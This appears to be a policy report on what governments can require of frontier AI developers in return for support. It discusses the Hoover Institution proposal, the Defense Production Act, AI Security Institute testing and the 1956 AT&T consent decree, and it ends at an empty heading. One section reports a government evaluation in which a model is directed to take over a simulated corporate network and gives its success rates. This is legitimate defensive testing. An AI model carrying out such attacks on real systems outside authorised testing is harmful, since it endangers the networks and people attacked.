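# What Governments Can Ask of Frontier AI Companies in Return for Support: Defence Work, Public Duties and Fair Competition

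## Why governments depend on a few AI developers for defensive work

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the usual examples, and few other companies can do the same work. Governments have come to need these companies for security. To find out what a hostile state or a criminal group could do with advanced AI, and to prepare against it, an agency needs models about as capable as the ones it fears. The companies in turn want things that governments control, including contracts, land, electricity, permits and legal protection. Governments must therefore decide, as they did with telephones and railways, what they may require of a private company that they both support and depend on.

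The defence industrial base is the set of private and public suppliers a country depends on for its defence, such as shipyards, munitions plants and satellite makers. Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024) expected some frontier AI capabilities to become part of that base in *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, an essay from Stanford University's Hoover Institution that proposed trading government support for public duties. An essential firm is a supplier whose loss or refusal would leave defensive work undone because no adequate substitute would be available in time. An obligation is a duty that a company accepts, or that a government imposes on it, in connection with support. Courts will enforce some obligations, while others depend on the company keeping its word.

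### Defensive work and product safety

To check a product's safety, evaluators take a model as the company built it, look at how customers might use or misuse it, and try to break its guardrails. Defensive work requires them to learn what an adversary could achieve, and an adversary may strip the guardrails out, train a model on military or criminal data, or use a design that no Western company sells. Evaluators therefore have to push models into doing harmful things, and Zelikow and colleagues think evaluators may sometimes have to train models for that purpose. They compare this to vaccine research, where scientists handle dangerous pathogens in high-security laboratories because they cannot design the vaccine otherwise.

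Companies have little commercial reason to do defensive work because it is unlikely to be profitable. They also lack the classified intelligence they would need to know which threats to look for. The two kinds of work overlap, since the same tests can serve both and the same companies are involved in both. The Hoover essay sets aside the question of how armed forces should use AI in combat.

### One test, step by step

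The AI Security Institute, a British government body founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. In 2026 it examined Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had announced on 7 April, and published the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

The institute tested Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network it had built. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control, and the institute estimated that a human would need about 20 hours. Staff gave the model access to the network, directed it to attack, and let it use up to 100 million tokens per attempt (a token is a word or part of a word, the unit in which a model reads and writes). Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the exercise, taking over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts and completing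 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, also from Anthropic, averaged 16 steps. On separate expert-level puzzles, in which a model has to find and exploit a single weakness, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. No model could complete any of these puzzles before April 2025.

The simulated network had no active defenders or defensive tooling, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off an alarm. The institute therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it access. The model also failed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which represents industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so the failure shows little about its skill with industrial systems. In tests by the AI Security Institute soon afterwards, a newer version of the same model finished "The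 Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10.

What the institute needed most from Anthropic was the model itself. *That Mythos moment*, a commentary by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, reports that the institute had early access to it. The institute also needed a lot of computing power. Ten attempts at one simulation, at up to 100 million tokens each, could use a billion tokens, and performance was still improving at the 100-million-token limit. The institute did not disclose in its evaluation the terms of its access or who paid. For its own part, the institute contributed experience in testing models' cyber skills, which it had done since 2023. It could therefore compare this model with its predecessors on equal terms, which an outsider with brief access could not have done.

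This defensive work required relatively little from the company, because the institute tested its model more or less as it was. Other defensive work would require more. Zelikow and colleagues describe governments retraining frontier models on classified data, or combining the two, under security that private firms probably cannot provide without state help.

### Why the institute could not build its own

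Zelikow and colleagues saw no prospect of public institutions in free countries matching the private companies' capital, staff and accumulated know-how in the foreseeable future. They also suspected that the costs of computing, energy and safety work make frontier AI a natural oligopoly, a market with room for only a few producers. Their essay offers no cost comparison to support this judgement, but the British test gives a reason to believe it that does not depend on costs. A state laboratory one step behind the frontier would have been using something like Claude Opus 4.6 and would have reported that no AI could finish the attack. To get the right answer, it would have had to be at the frontier in the month of the test, and then stay there.

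Governments can reduce this dependence by funding their national laboratories, as the essay recommends, and the United States has plans for secure computing at Oak Ridge and Lawrence Livermore. Governments can also use open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run and retrain them without permission. These models are better test subjects for some questions because attackers can get them too, but they are a poor guide to what the best models can do while the best models stay closed.

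The same results suggest that a firm can be essential for one purpose and replaceable for another. Only Anthropic could help the British government find out what Mythos Preview could do, but OpenAI soon had a model that could also be used to test whether any AI could carry out a 32-step attack. A government that pays a company because nobody else can do the work should specify that work, and check whether this is still true before renewing the agreement.

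### Direct and indirect support

Support means anything of value that a government gives a firm. Direct support is money provided through a contract, grant, loan or purchase of shares. Indirect support is everything else, such as a site on public land, a power grid connection, a faster permit, government data, protection from lawsuits or help with sales abroad.

Indirect support may well matter more to frontier developers. Governments can sign long contracts that do not depend on each year's budget, but Zelikow and colleagues doubted that government revenue could sustain companies that raise most of their money from private investors. A permit or a power line that lets a company build sooner can be worth more to those investors than a modest contract.

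The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is a good example of support that costs the government little money. The law gives companies privacy and liability protection when they share data about cyber threats with the government and with each other. It lapsed briefly in autumn 2025 and again in early 2026. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) describes how industry associations pressed Congress in July 2026 not to let it lapse a third time. They argued that Gold Eagle, the Treasury Department's new clearing house for finding and patching vulnerabilities, depended on the law's protections.

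Whether support is direct or indirect affects what a government can ask in return. Direct support normally comes with a signed agreement, and an official can write a duty into it. Much indirect support comes from a general law that covers every company meeting its terms, so the duty has to go into the law. The 2015 act includes a small duty of this kind. Before sharing threat data, a company must remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat.

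### Instruments that can carry an obligation

Seven instruments recur in the dealings between governments and companies. The table describes them mainly as American law treats them.

| Instrument | How the government enforces it | Where it is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Contract term | The agency withholds payment, terminates for default, claims damages or bars the firm from future contracts | The duty usually ends with the contract |
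| Grant condition | The agency holds back instalments, disallows costs, ends the award or demands money back | Leverage falls once the firm has the last payment |
| Lease | The agency, as landlord, claims damages or ends the lease | Eviction is drastic, and most duties concern the site |
| Merger or antitrust order | A court punishes breach of its decree as contempt; the Federal Trade Commission can seek civil penalties for breach of its own orders | The government first needs a merger or a suspected violation |
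| Shareholding | The government votes its shares, or uses board seats and vetoes if it negotiated them | A small stake without special rights gives little control, and the state gains from profits it may want to limit |
| Statute | Regulators impose fines, courts issue injunctions and, for some breaches, prosecutors bring charges | The legislature has to pass it, and can let it lapse |
| Voluntary pledge | No direct remedy, though the Federal Trade Commission may treat a broken public promise as deception | The company can withdraw it |

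Several of these remedies work by ending the relationship. An agency that cannot do its defensive work without a company will hesitate to terminate the contract or evict the data centre, and the company knows this. The agency can more believably threaten a smaller sanction, such as withholding an instalment or imposing a penalty for each breach.

If a developer promises the government that it will treat businesses building on its model fairly, and then breaks that promise, those businesses usually cannot enforce it themselves because they are not parties to the contract or court decree. They have to persuade an official to act, unless a statute gives them a right to sue.

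Statutes also bind a whole class of companies without a separate bargain with each, but those companies can lobby against a bill before it passes. In November 2026 more than three dozen industry associations asked Congress to drop a Senate provision that could restrict share buybacks by defence firms, according to Defense Daily's *Industry Groups ‘Urge’ Congress To Block Stock Buyback Restriction*. Companies resist pledges less because pledges require less of them. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen AI companies promised not to publish models whose risks exceeded thresholds that the companies would set themselves. An agency can make such a pledge enforceable by copying it into a contract.

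### The Defense Production Act

The United States has one statute, the Defense Production Act (DPA), that lets the government both compel companies and pay them. Congress passed it in 1950, during the Korean War, to make sure industry could supply the armed forces. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes the three parts of the act still in force, which keep their original numbers.

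Under Title I of the Defense Production Act, the president can make a company accept a federal contract and put it ahead of other customers' orders when national defence requires it. Wilful refusal is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. Commerce Department regulations do let a supplier turn down an order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale. Zelikow and colleagues think the government could use Title I to claim advanced chips or to pool several companies' computing power. In 2026 the Defense Department threatened to use the Act against Anthropic in a dispute over how the military could use the company's models.

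Under Title III, the government can pay companies to build industrial capacity through loans, loan guarantees, purchases, purchase commitments and subsidies. The president generally has to determine first that certain conditions exist, such as a product being essential to national defence. The Hoover essay treats a clause in this title, on moving new technology from commercial research into defence, as sufficient authority for a partnership with AI companies, and describes the power as coercive. The description is hard to reconcile with the Congressional Research Service's account, in which Title III offers incentives and the powers to compel companies are in Title I.

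In practice, the required determination has not been hard to make. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports that a $1 billion appropriation from 2025 funded awards of $42 million for a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York, up to $425 million for 13 coal-fired power plants and up to $75 million for a coal export terminal. Officials announced several of the awards beside Republican candidates in close races. In *The Defense Production Act*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) objects that presidents of both parties have used an ever wider idea of national defence to subsidise industries they favour. An AI data centre would easily fit within that idea. It would be harder to make sure the public got something back, because a determination that a product is essential does not by itself put any duty on the company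 that receives the money.

Two of the general provisions in Title VII of the Defense Production Act bear on AI. One lets the government demand information from companies. President Biden used it in October 2023 to make developers report on their largest training runs, in an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. The other allows voluntary agreements, in which competing companies plan together for national defence. Trump invoked it for munitions makers in June 2026, and a Pentagon official quoted in CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* said he wanted the "collective wisdom" of the assembled companies on supply problems. These agreements attract companies because they offer legal protection. Defense Daily's *Trump Leverages Defense Production Act To Boost Munitions Collaboration Within Industry* notes that participants may cooperate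 in ways that might otherwise count as anti-competitive. Frontier developers could share findings about attacks in the same way, but because few companies compete in their market, the government would have to watch what else they discussed.

Overall, the Act is better at securing service for the government than at protecting anyone else. A priority order lets the government be served before other customers, but it doesn't help a small company waiting behind it. Duties to the public would have to come from the conditions that officials attach to Title III money, or from another law.

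### Is the Act in force?

Most of the Defense Production Act's powers are temporary and currently run until 11 December 2026. Congress has lately extended them a few months at a time. They lapsed on 30 September 2025, and Congress revived them only in November, until 30 January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). The annual defence bill then extended them to 30 September 2026. A stopgap spending law, which Trump signed in early September, moved the expiry date to 11 December, according to the text in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026). The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026) lists defence production among the authorities the law extends.

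The pending DPA Modernization Act would renew the powers for longer, until 30 September 2031. A House committee approved it by 41 votes to 0 in April 2026, but it had no Senate counterpart by mid-August. The bill would let the president issue priority orders only in a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. It would also raise the cap on uncommitted money in the DPA fund from $750 million to $2 billion. AI companies would probably be less exposed to compulsion and more likely to receive money.

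Congress had little time left to pass an extension. On 17 November, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), lawmakers still had to settle the annual defence bill and the Pentagon's funding before a new majority took over. If they do not pass an extension by the December date, the president will lose priority orders, Title III incentives and the power to demand information. The section on voluntary agreements will remain because it has no expiry date.

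## The 2024 proposal to trade support for public duties

Zelikow and colleagues did not set out their proposal as a formal argument, but the reasoning in the Hoover essay comes to four premises:

1. A government can find out what hostile actors could do with advanced AI, and prepare against it, only if it has the use of models at the frontier.
2. Only a handful of private companies can build those models, and governments cannot match them.
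3. Governments therefore have an interest in those companies staying inventive and well funded.
4. A company could turn government support into an unfair advantage over its rivals and customers.

They conclude that governments that help sustain these companies may ask them to accept obligations that protect the public and keep competition healthy among businesses that apply AI. They want governments and the companies to start working out terms whether or not governments later decide to pursue artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds the upper limits of human ability in all or most cognitive fields).

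Dependence on the companies is a reason to help them, and the risk that a company will misuse the help is a reason to impose duties in return. Someone could accept either reason without the other. For example, an opponent of subsidies might agree that supported companies need watching but still think the government should not support them.

How far the duties go depends on why a government imposes them. If the only worry is misuse of support, the duties need only stop the company from using public help against its competitors. Zelikow and colleagues also mention "reciprocal duties", the idea that a company owes the public something in return for support, which could include duties unrelated to competition. They do not choose between these two reasons.

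### What the two sides would negotiate

Zelikow and colleagues list ten issues for the negotiation. One is the government's legal authority, which they find in the Defense Production Act, and another is what the companies would owe. Most of the others are things companies need and governments can supply, speed up or withhold.

On the question of land, Zelikow and colleagues note that environmental reviews have added years to large American building projects. OpenAI had proposed "AI Economic Zones", which would give states incentives to approve AI infrastructure faster. Zelikow and colleagues think this proposal understates the difficulties, and would rather remove obstacles for a small number of projects that serve allied defence. They take the same approach to electricity, because state, local and tribal authorities and the courts could hold up a power line even if the federal government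 waived all its own rules. They expect a narrow law on rights of way for urgent defence work to pass more easily than a broad one.

This preference for narrow help affects what governments can ask for in return. Making permits easier for everyone favours no company, so it gives officials little basis for asking for anything back. If they help only five data centres, each owner gets something its rivals lack. Officials then have a stronger claim to set conditions, and more need to, because they have given some companies an advantage over others.

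The list also covers advanced chips, and government data that officials now release only for approved uses. Companies that recruit worldwide want help with immigration law and limits on the security restrictions that would apply to foreign staff. Companies also want protection from lawsuits. Zelikow and colleagues suggest that public institutes publish guidance on good practice. Courts could treat this guidance as a safe harbour, giving companies that follow it a strong defence against negligence claims. Hostile states may target data centres as these become more important, so companies will look to governments for warnings and active defence.

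### Duties to customers and limits on integration

The essay has only two paragraphs on what companies would owe. The first compares their duties to those of innkeepers, ferrymen and carriers, who under English and American common law had to serve anyone who could pay a reasonable price. Lawyers called these trades "common callings", and legislators later imposed similar duties on railways as "common carriers". Zelikow and colleagues call the analogies "only suggestive".

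The railway analogy calls for some caution because a frontier developer has to turn some customers away. Carrying everyone's grain does little harm, but selling an unrestricted model to everyone may equip a criminal group. Zelikow and colleagues allow for this when they refer to services that companies must "offer (or withhold)" to the businesses and countries that want advanced AI. A workable duty would therefore need a list of acceptable reasons for refusal. Without one, a developer could cite safety when it refuses a competitor, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether the reason was genuine.

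In the second paragraph, on competition, Zelikow and colleagues recall that American governments used to limit both vertical and horizontal integration, so that companies with a special role and special support could not exploit that support unfairly. A company integrates vertically when it enters a business above or below its own in the supply chain, as when a model developer builds its own chips or sells its own legal software. It integrates horizontally when it buys or merges with a direct rival.

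Suppose a government gives a developer a faster grid connection because it needs the developer's models for defensive work. The developer opens its new data centre a year before its rivals. It uses the cheap spare computing power to sell its own coding assistant for less than outside companies pay to run theirs on the same model. The outside companies lose customers because of a decision officials made for security reasons.

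Officials could forbid the developer to sell coding assistants, make it run that business through a separate company, or let it stay in the business under a non-discrimination duty. That duty would oblige it to supply outside customers on terms comparable to those it gives its own divisions. A ban is simpler to police because an inspector only has to check whether the company sells the product, but it deprives customers of a product they might prefer. A non-discrimination duty keeps the product on sale, but somebody then has to compare the prices, speed and early access that outside customers and the company's own divisions get, and the company controls all the records. Zelikow and colleagues do not say which option they would use.

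### Money and the government's own interest

Zelikow and colleagues argue that a government relying on the companies has reason to want them to be profitable, because private investors supply most of their capital. If that investment stopped, public money would have to replace it. In an interview with the Hoover Institution, Zelikow said the aim was to use the companies' computing power, skills and capital without relying mostly on taxpayers' money and government hiring.

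A duty to treat outside customers fairly is worth having only if it stops the company from doing something profitable, so an official who wants the company to look attractive to investors has a reason to keep the duty weak. Zelikow and colleagues do not discuss this conflict. A government could reduce it by having the duty enforced by a regulator that does not buy from the company.

They also expect a government that provides capital to gain more say in how a company handles the risks of its technology. That depends on the company's voting rules, as Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its first public share sale, shows. A special share held by a company of the co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to shareholders. A trust whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic generally chooses the majority of the board. A government could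 not outvote the founders however many ordinary shares it bought, so it would also have to negotiate for special rights.

### Partnership, with coercion in reserve

Zelikow and colleagues want a partnership in which companies can "flourish if they can perform", and advise American officials against relying too heavily on "nationalization or blunt coercion". This may be because, in their account, the best staff are scarce, come from many countries and can change employers. Enough of them must believe that the work makes many countries safer, not only the United States. If a government seized a laboratory and its computers, the staff might leave.

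The plan still includes coercion. Zelikow and colleagues point out that the Defense Production Act would let the government commandeer production from Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. A company negotiating with the government would know about this power even if nobody mentioned it.

Zelikow told the Hoover Institution that earlier American partnerships in oil and gas, telecommunications and aerospace were instructive precedents. He contrasted them with nuclear energy, where governments did the main work and held the main capabilities themselves. He did not discuss a weakness in the aerospace example. By his own account, that industry relied mainly on government contracts for about its first generation. Aerospace companies accepted the government's terms because it was their main customer, whereas frontier developers now have millions of other customers.

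### What the proposal leaves open

Zelikow and colleagues speak of companies that "play a special role" and receive special support, but give no test for either. Depending on how strict the test is, it might cover only essential firms, or every developer with a government contract and the cloud companies that host its models. They also do not settle which duties should apply, beyond fair competition and those suggested by the analogy with carriers.

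Zelikow and colleagues say least about enforcement, and they do not specify who should hold developers to their promises. They propose a public body to evaluate threats, working inside and outside the companies while protecting their trade secrets. This body should not regulate the industry, they write, and should keep national regulators at arm's length. There is good reason for this separation, because companies will share less with an evaluator that might fine them. But it means that the officials who know most about how a developer behaves would not be responsible for enforcing its commitments.

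The proposed coalition widens the gap, because the essay contains no procedure for complaints that cross borders. If Britain and the United States both support a developer and it treats a British software company badly, the company might complain in London about a condition written in Washington.

### How far behind are the alternatives?

The claim that only a few companies can do the work depends partly on how long their lead lasts. Epoch AI (2026), a research group that measures AI progress, compared models using its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. It found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, which is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the gap had widened slightly since October 2025.

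How far open models lag depends on the skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that they trailed by about seven months on a test of reasoning about pictures of half-built furniture. They may be closer in ordinary commercial work. In August, *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) judged that two open models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, could do many of the coding and agentic tasks (multi-step jobs done with little supervision) that have driven Anthropic's rapid growth. Developers can also tune a model to well-known public tests, so a general index may understate the gap on unfamiliar problems, which defensive work often involves.

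A four-month lag supports the first premise for urgent work but undermines it for longer projects. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the model that finished the British institute's simulated attack, in April 2026. If the average lag held for cyber skills, anyone could have downloaded a comparable model by about August. A government that tested the closed model in April would have had those months to warn hospitals and patch its own systems. That work would have required a frontier model, but an agency whose project will take two years doesn't need one.

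A government therefore gets mainly early access in return for its support, and it should judge whether the exchange is worthwhile by what it can do with the extra months. Early access is worth much less if nobody is ready to act on the findings.

The government's bargaining power also depends on the number of suppliers. In July 2025 the Pentagon's digital and AI office, CDAO (2025), made awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. When four companies can do a job, the government relies on the group more than on any one company, so it can bargain with each. It loses that advantage when only one has the required skill, as Anthropic briefly did in spring 2026.

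Judging by the 2026 figures, governments trying to match the companies would have less trouble raising the money than spending it quickly and keeping staff. Anthropic's amended prospectus lists $895.4 billion in computing and infrastructure commitments, of which $70 billion is due within twelve months, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). The United States could raise $70 billion in a year if Congress chose to, but most other governments could not.

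### What government money can buy

The Pentagon's awards of July 2025 each had a ceiling of $200 million. Bowden (2025), in *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts*, lists them as two-year contracts, so a company could expect at most about $100 million a year. Anthropic's published accounts show how much that sum matters to a developer. The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026) gives Anthropic's revenue around the time of the award and its reserves a year later, and Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) gives its latest quarterly revenue.

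| Anthropic's finances | Amount | The $200 million ceiling as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, April to June 2025 | $787 million | 25% |
| Revenue, July to September 2026 | $16.96 billion | 1.2% |
| Cash and short-term investments, 30 June 2026 | $131.7 billion | 0.15% |
| Computing and infrastructure spending due within 12 months | $70 billion | 0.3% |

When the Pentagon awarded the contract in July 2025, its ceiling equalled about three weeks of Anthropic's revenue. By the third quarter of 2026, the company took in that much in about 26 hours. The contract had looked like serious leverage when it was awarded, but fifteen months later it was negligible relative to Anthropic's revenue. The change came from the company growing more than twentyfold, not from anything the government did to weaken its own position.

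Reuters saw the prospectus before publication and reported, in an article carried by Mint as *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*, that contracts with government agencies bring in less than 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue. President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models in February 2026, so a developer still on good terms with Washington might earn a larger share from federal contracts. Even so, federal sales would have to grow many times over before the threat of losing them could make a company give up a profitable way of treating its commercial customers.

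Private capital has been just as plentiful. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 and received about $79.4 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The sale raised $81.3 billion in total, breaking the record SpaceX had set in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that day that the company "will not bend to either business or political pressure" and that the money strengthened its resolve. He was talking about safety, but a company with that much cash can also refuse conditions simply because they are expensive.

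This weakens the case for direct support more than it weakens the government's interest in the companies' financial health. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic's revenue would be about $68 billion a year, slightly less than the computing bill due in the next twelve months. It made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, after an operating profit of $974 million in the previous one. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that customers could spend less or switch to cheaper or open-source models. If revenue stalled while the computing commitments remained, a developer that defensive work depended on might need rescuing. A government could then ask for a great deal in return, but it would be negotiating in a hurry, so it would do better to write the conditions for a rescue beforehand.

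### Permission as leverage

Governments have more power over companies through rules on what they may build and sell than through contracts. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed worldwide export restrictions on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company disabled them for all customers to be sure of complying. The department later lifted the restrictions. At Anthropic's revenue in the following quarter, a halt to all sales would have cost it about $184 million a day, close to the Pentagon contract's $200 million ceiling. The actual loss must have been smaller, since other models stayed on sale, but no decision about a contract of that size could have had a comparable effect. Anthropic now warns investors that similar actions could happen again, and that the government's opinion of it could affect its dealings with commercial customers.

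This kind of power is effective for stopping something but poorly suited to securing steady good conduct. A ban hurts the businesses that build on the model as much as it hurts the developer, so an official could hardly use one to punish the developer for mistreating those businesses. Officials would also have to show that an export restriction served the law's security purpose, and a court might well reject one imposed to get a software company a better price. A commentator quoted by Fortune (2026) thought that the June order would have a "chilling effect" on research, that OpenAI would be more hesitant to release its next model, and that foreign customers would drift towards suppliers in their own countries.

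Governments can attach conditions more easily to land and electricity, because they can set terms when they grant a permit. The sums are also large. If a tenth of Anthropic's $70 billion in computing sat idle for one month while its owners waited for a grid connection, about $580 million of capacity would go unused, nearly three times the Pentagon ceiling. But the permit often goes to a company other than the developer. Anthropic's commitments include arrangements with Amazon and Google, so the company applying for the power line may be a landlord or a cloud provider. Each tenant would then have to accept, in its lease, any duty about how the developer treats its customers.

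Control over permission gives a government more leverage than money does, but only at certain moments. A developer needs a grid connection before its data centre opens, and afterwards officials have much less to withhold. A condition meant to last should carry its own penalty, because the government can grant the same permit only once.

### Is unfair advantage a real danger?

Anthropic's accounts show that a developer can quickly become a competitor of its own customers. Outside businesses use Anthropic's developer platform to build products on its models, and its own applications, such as Claude Code, compete with some of those products. Between July and September 2026, more than half of Anthropic's customers spending at least $100,000 a year used both the platform and at least one of its applications, up from around 30% in the last quarter of 2025.

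These figures show that Anthropic has the means and a motive to favour its own applications. They are not evidence that it did so, still less that it used government support to do so, since customers may simply have liked the applications. Means and motive are normally enough to justify a precaution that imposes little burden, such as a promise to publish the prices and release dates that apply to outside customers. Forbidding a developer to sell applications would need evidence of actual harm, because it would remove products that thousands of businesses have chosen.

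### Would the bargain protect the leaders?

The AI Now Institute and Data & Society, two American research groups, have objected that government support for AI entrenches the leading companies. Parts of the Hoover proposal support this objection. Fast permits for a few projects would go to companies able to build large data centres now. A safe harbour based on current best practice would favour the companies whose practices the guidance described. Zelikow and colleagues also want a presumption against publishing frontier model weights without independent evaluation, which has good security reasons behind it but would slow the open models that put pressure on prices. They showed drafts to representatives of leading AI companies, and Schmidt once ran Google.

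A defender of the bargain can reply that private capital is the leading companies' main protection from competition. Epoch AI reports that the largest cloud companies' spending on data centres and equipment has quadrupled since the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. A $200 million contract adds almost nothing to that barrier. This reply is convincing for direct payments, but less so for permits, power and legal protection, which money cannot always buy. Public duties are meant to remedy this, but they can also entrench a company by letting it argue that it has earned its privileged position. Governments could limit this by offering the same support to any company that meets published conditions, and by requiring all companies to reapply every few years.

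### Public AI as an alternative

The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university research centre, has argued that publicly owned AI capacity and utility-style regulation of private companies would serve national security better than relying on contractors. A public laboratory would have no shareholders to satisfy and no applications of its own to favour. It could also do unprofitable defensive work that private companies would have to be persuaded to do.

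The usual objection to a public laboratory is its cost, and this is partly right. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure expenses rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, in the first nine months of 2026, which implies a total of nearly $19 billion. A public laboratory would not need to spend that much, since a large part presumably went on serving paying customers. But it would still have to buy chips in the same market and hire from the same small pool of researchers at government salaries.

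A cheaper version would start from open-weight models and retrain them on classified data in national laboratories. These laboratories would work about four months behind the frontier, by Epoch's average, which is good enough for many countermeasures but too late for early warning. They would also depend on developers continuing to release strong open-weight models, and both models that Cloutier and colleagues singled out come from Chinese developers. Public capacity would give the government somewhere else to take part of its work, and so a better bargaining position with the private companies, though it would not replace them.

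Another objection to the Hoover bargain is that a legislature can regulate AI companies like public utilities, requiring them to treat customers fairly without giving them anything in return. The duty would apply even to a rich developer that had refused support, and it would continue after a contract ended. Regulation is the stronger course for a country able to pass such a law. The bargain is mainly useful where the legislature is deadlocked, or where officials want to try out a duty on a few companies before writing it into law.

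### Security and safety standards

A different objection is that national security arguments can lower the standards that AI has to meet, which researchers at the AI Now Institute have called safety co-option. Officials who believe that the country is in a race may accept failures from an AI system that they would never accept from aircraft software. The Hoover bargain could add to this pressure, because the government would depend on a developer and want it to prosper while also writing the guidance that shields it from lawsuits.

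Zelikow and colleagues do provide some protection. They say companies "should not grade their own homework", and they want public institutes to judge the quality of the companies' testing. They also point out that if an institute found catastrophic risks far greater than any likely benefit, the company would face enough liability to bankrupt it. That threat is effective only if the institute is free to publish such a finding about a company that its own government relies on. A legislature could help by giving the evaluators a budget and a right to publish that the agencies buying the models cannot take away.

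## AT&T and the 1956 consent decree

In January 1956 the United States government settled an antitrust suit against the telephone company AT&T on terms that resemble the Hoover bargain. AT&T was kept intact, largely because defence officials insisted that the country needed it whole. In return it had to license its patents to anyone who applied and stay out of almost every business except regulated telecommunications and government work. Economists have since measured how much this licensing requirement helped inventors outside the company.

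### The suit to separate Western Electric

Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017) estimate in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* that AT&T owned or controlled 98% of US long-distance telephone facilities and 85% of local ones. Its operating companies bought their equipment from an AT&T subsidiary, Western Electric, which made more than 90% of US telecommunications equipment. Another subsidiary, Bell Labs, did the research. The whole group was called the Bell System.

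The Justice Department sued on 14 January 1949, accusing the Bell System of foreclosure, which means using control of an input to shut out or weaken rivals that need it. The department said that Bell refused to license patents that rival manufacturers needed, and that exclusive contracts tied the operating companies to Western Electric, leaving rivals with almost nobody to sell to. It asked the court to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split Western Electric into three competing manufacturers. It also wanted AT&T to buy equipment by competitive bidding and license its patents at reasonable royalties.

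### The defence work

Bell Labs worked on about a thousand military projects during the Second World War, including radar, tank radios and enciphering machines. In 1949, the year of the lawsuit, President Truman asked the Bell System to take over Sandia Laboratory, which designs the non-nuclear parts of nuclear weapons. Western Electric set up a subsidiary to run the laboratory without profit or fee, according to a handbook the company issued in the 1960s. Western Electric was also the Army's main contractor for the Nike anti-aircraft missiles.

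In early 1952 AT&T, with the Defense Department's support, got the lawsuit frozen on the grounds that the Korean War effort needed the company. After President Eisenhower took office in 1953, AT&T lobbied to have the case dismissed. His attorney general, Herbert Brownell, invited the company to suggest concessions that would do it "no real injury". The defense secretary, Charles Wilson, wrote to Brownell that separating Western Electric from Bell would be "contrary to the vital interests of our nation".

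Sandia alone does not prove Wilson's point. The government owned the laboratory and paid its staff, who were not Bell employees. The University of California had managed the work until it asked to be relieved, so the government might have been able to change managers again. Wilson had a better case if the military depended on one company doing both research and manufacturing, as it may have for radar and missiles, but nobody tested that claim in court.

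In June 1954 AT&T sent the Justice Department a list of concessions it would accept. The only major one was to license its patents at reasonable royalties. Eighteen months later the department said it was ready to consider a decree of that general kind. Judge Thomas Meaney signed the final version on 24 January 1956. Judge Biunno later noted in *United States v. Western Elec. Co., Inc* (1981) that the court had heard no testimony and decided no issue of fact or law.

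### What AT&T had to license

Compulsory licensing obliges a patent owner to let others use its inventions. The decree covered existing and future patents, but what an applicant paid depended on the patent's date, on who was applying, and on the 1932 agreements under which Bell had exchanged patent rights with General Electric, Westinghouse and the Radio Corporation of America (RCA).

| Bell patents | Applicant | Royalty |
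|---|---|---|
| Issued before the decree and covered by the 1932 exchange | Anyone except the three companies | None |
| Issued before the decree and covered by the 1932 exchange | General Electric, RCA or Westinghouse | Reasonable, or none if the applicant licensed its own earlier patents to Bell free |
| All other existing patents, and all future ones | Anyone | Reasonable |

Before the decree, Bell had usually charged royalties of 1% to 6% of the net sales price. The decree barred it from restricting what a licensee made and required it to charge later licensees comparable royalties. If Bell and an applicant could not agree on a royalty within 90 days, either could ask the court to set one, and Bell had to prove that its proposed rate was reasonable. In return, Bell could demand licences, at reasonable royalties, to applicants' patents on equipment useful for telephone service.

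A patent describes an invention, but not always how to manufacture it well, so American licensees could also buy Western Electric's manufacturing drawings and specifications. The price was based on the cost of supplying them and a reasonable share of development costs. Government agencies could restrict these transfers on national security grounds.

### Where AT&T could do business

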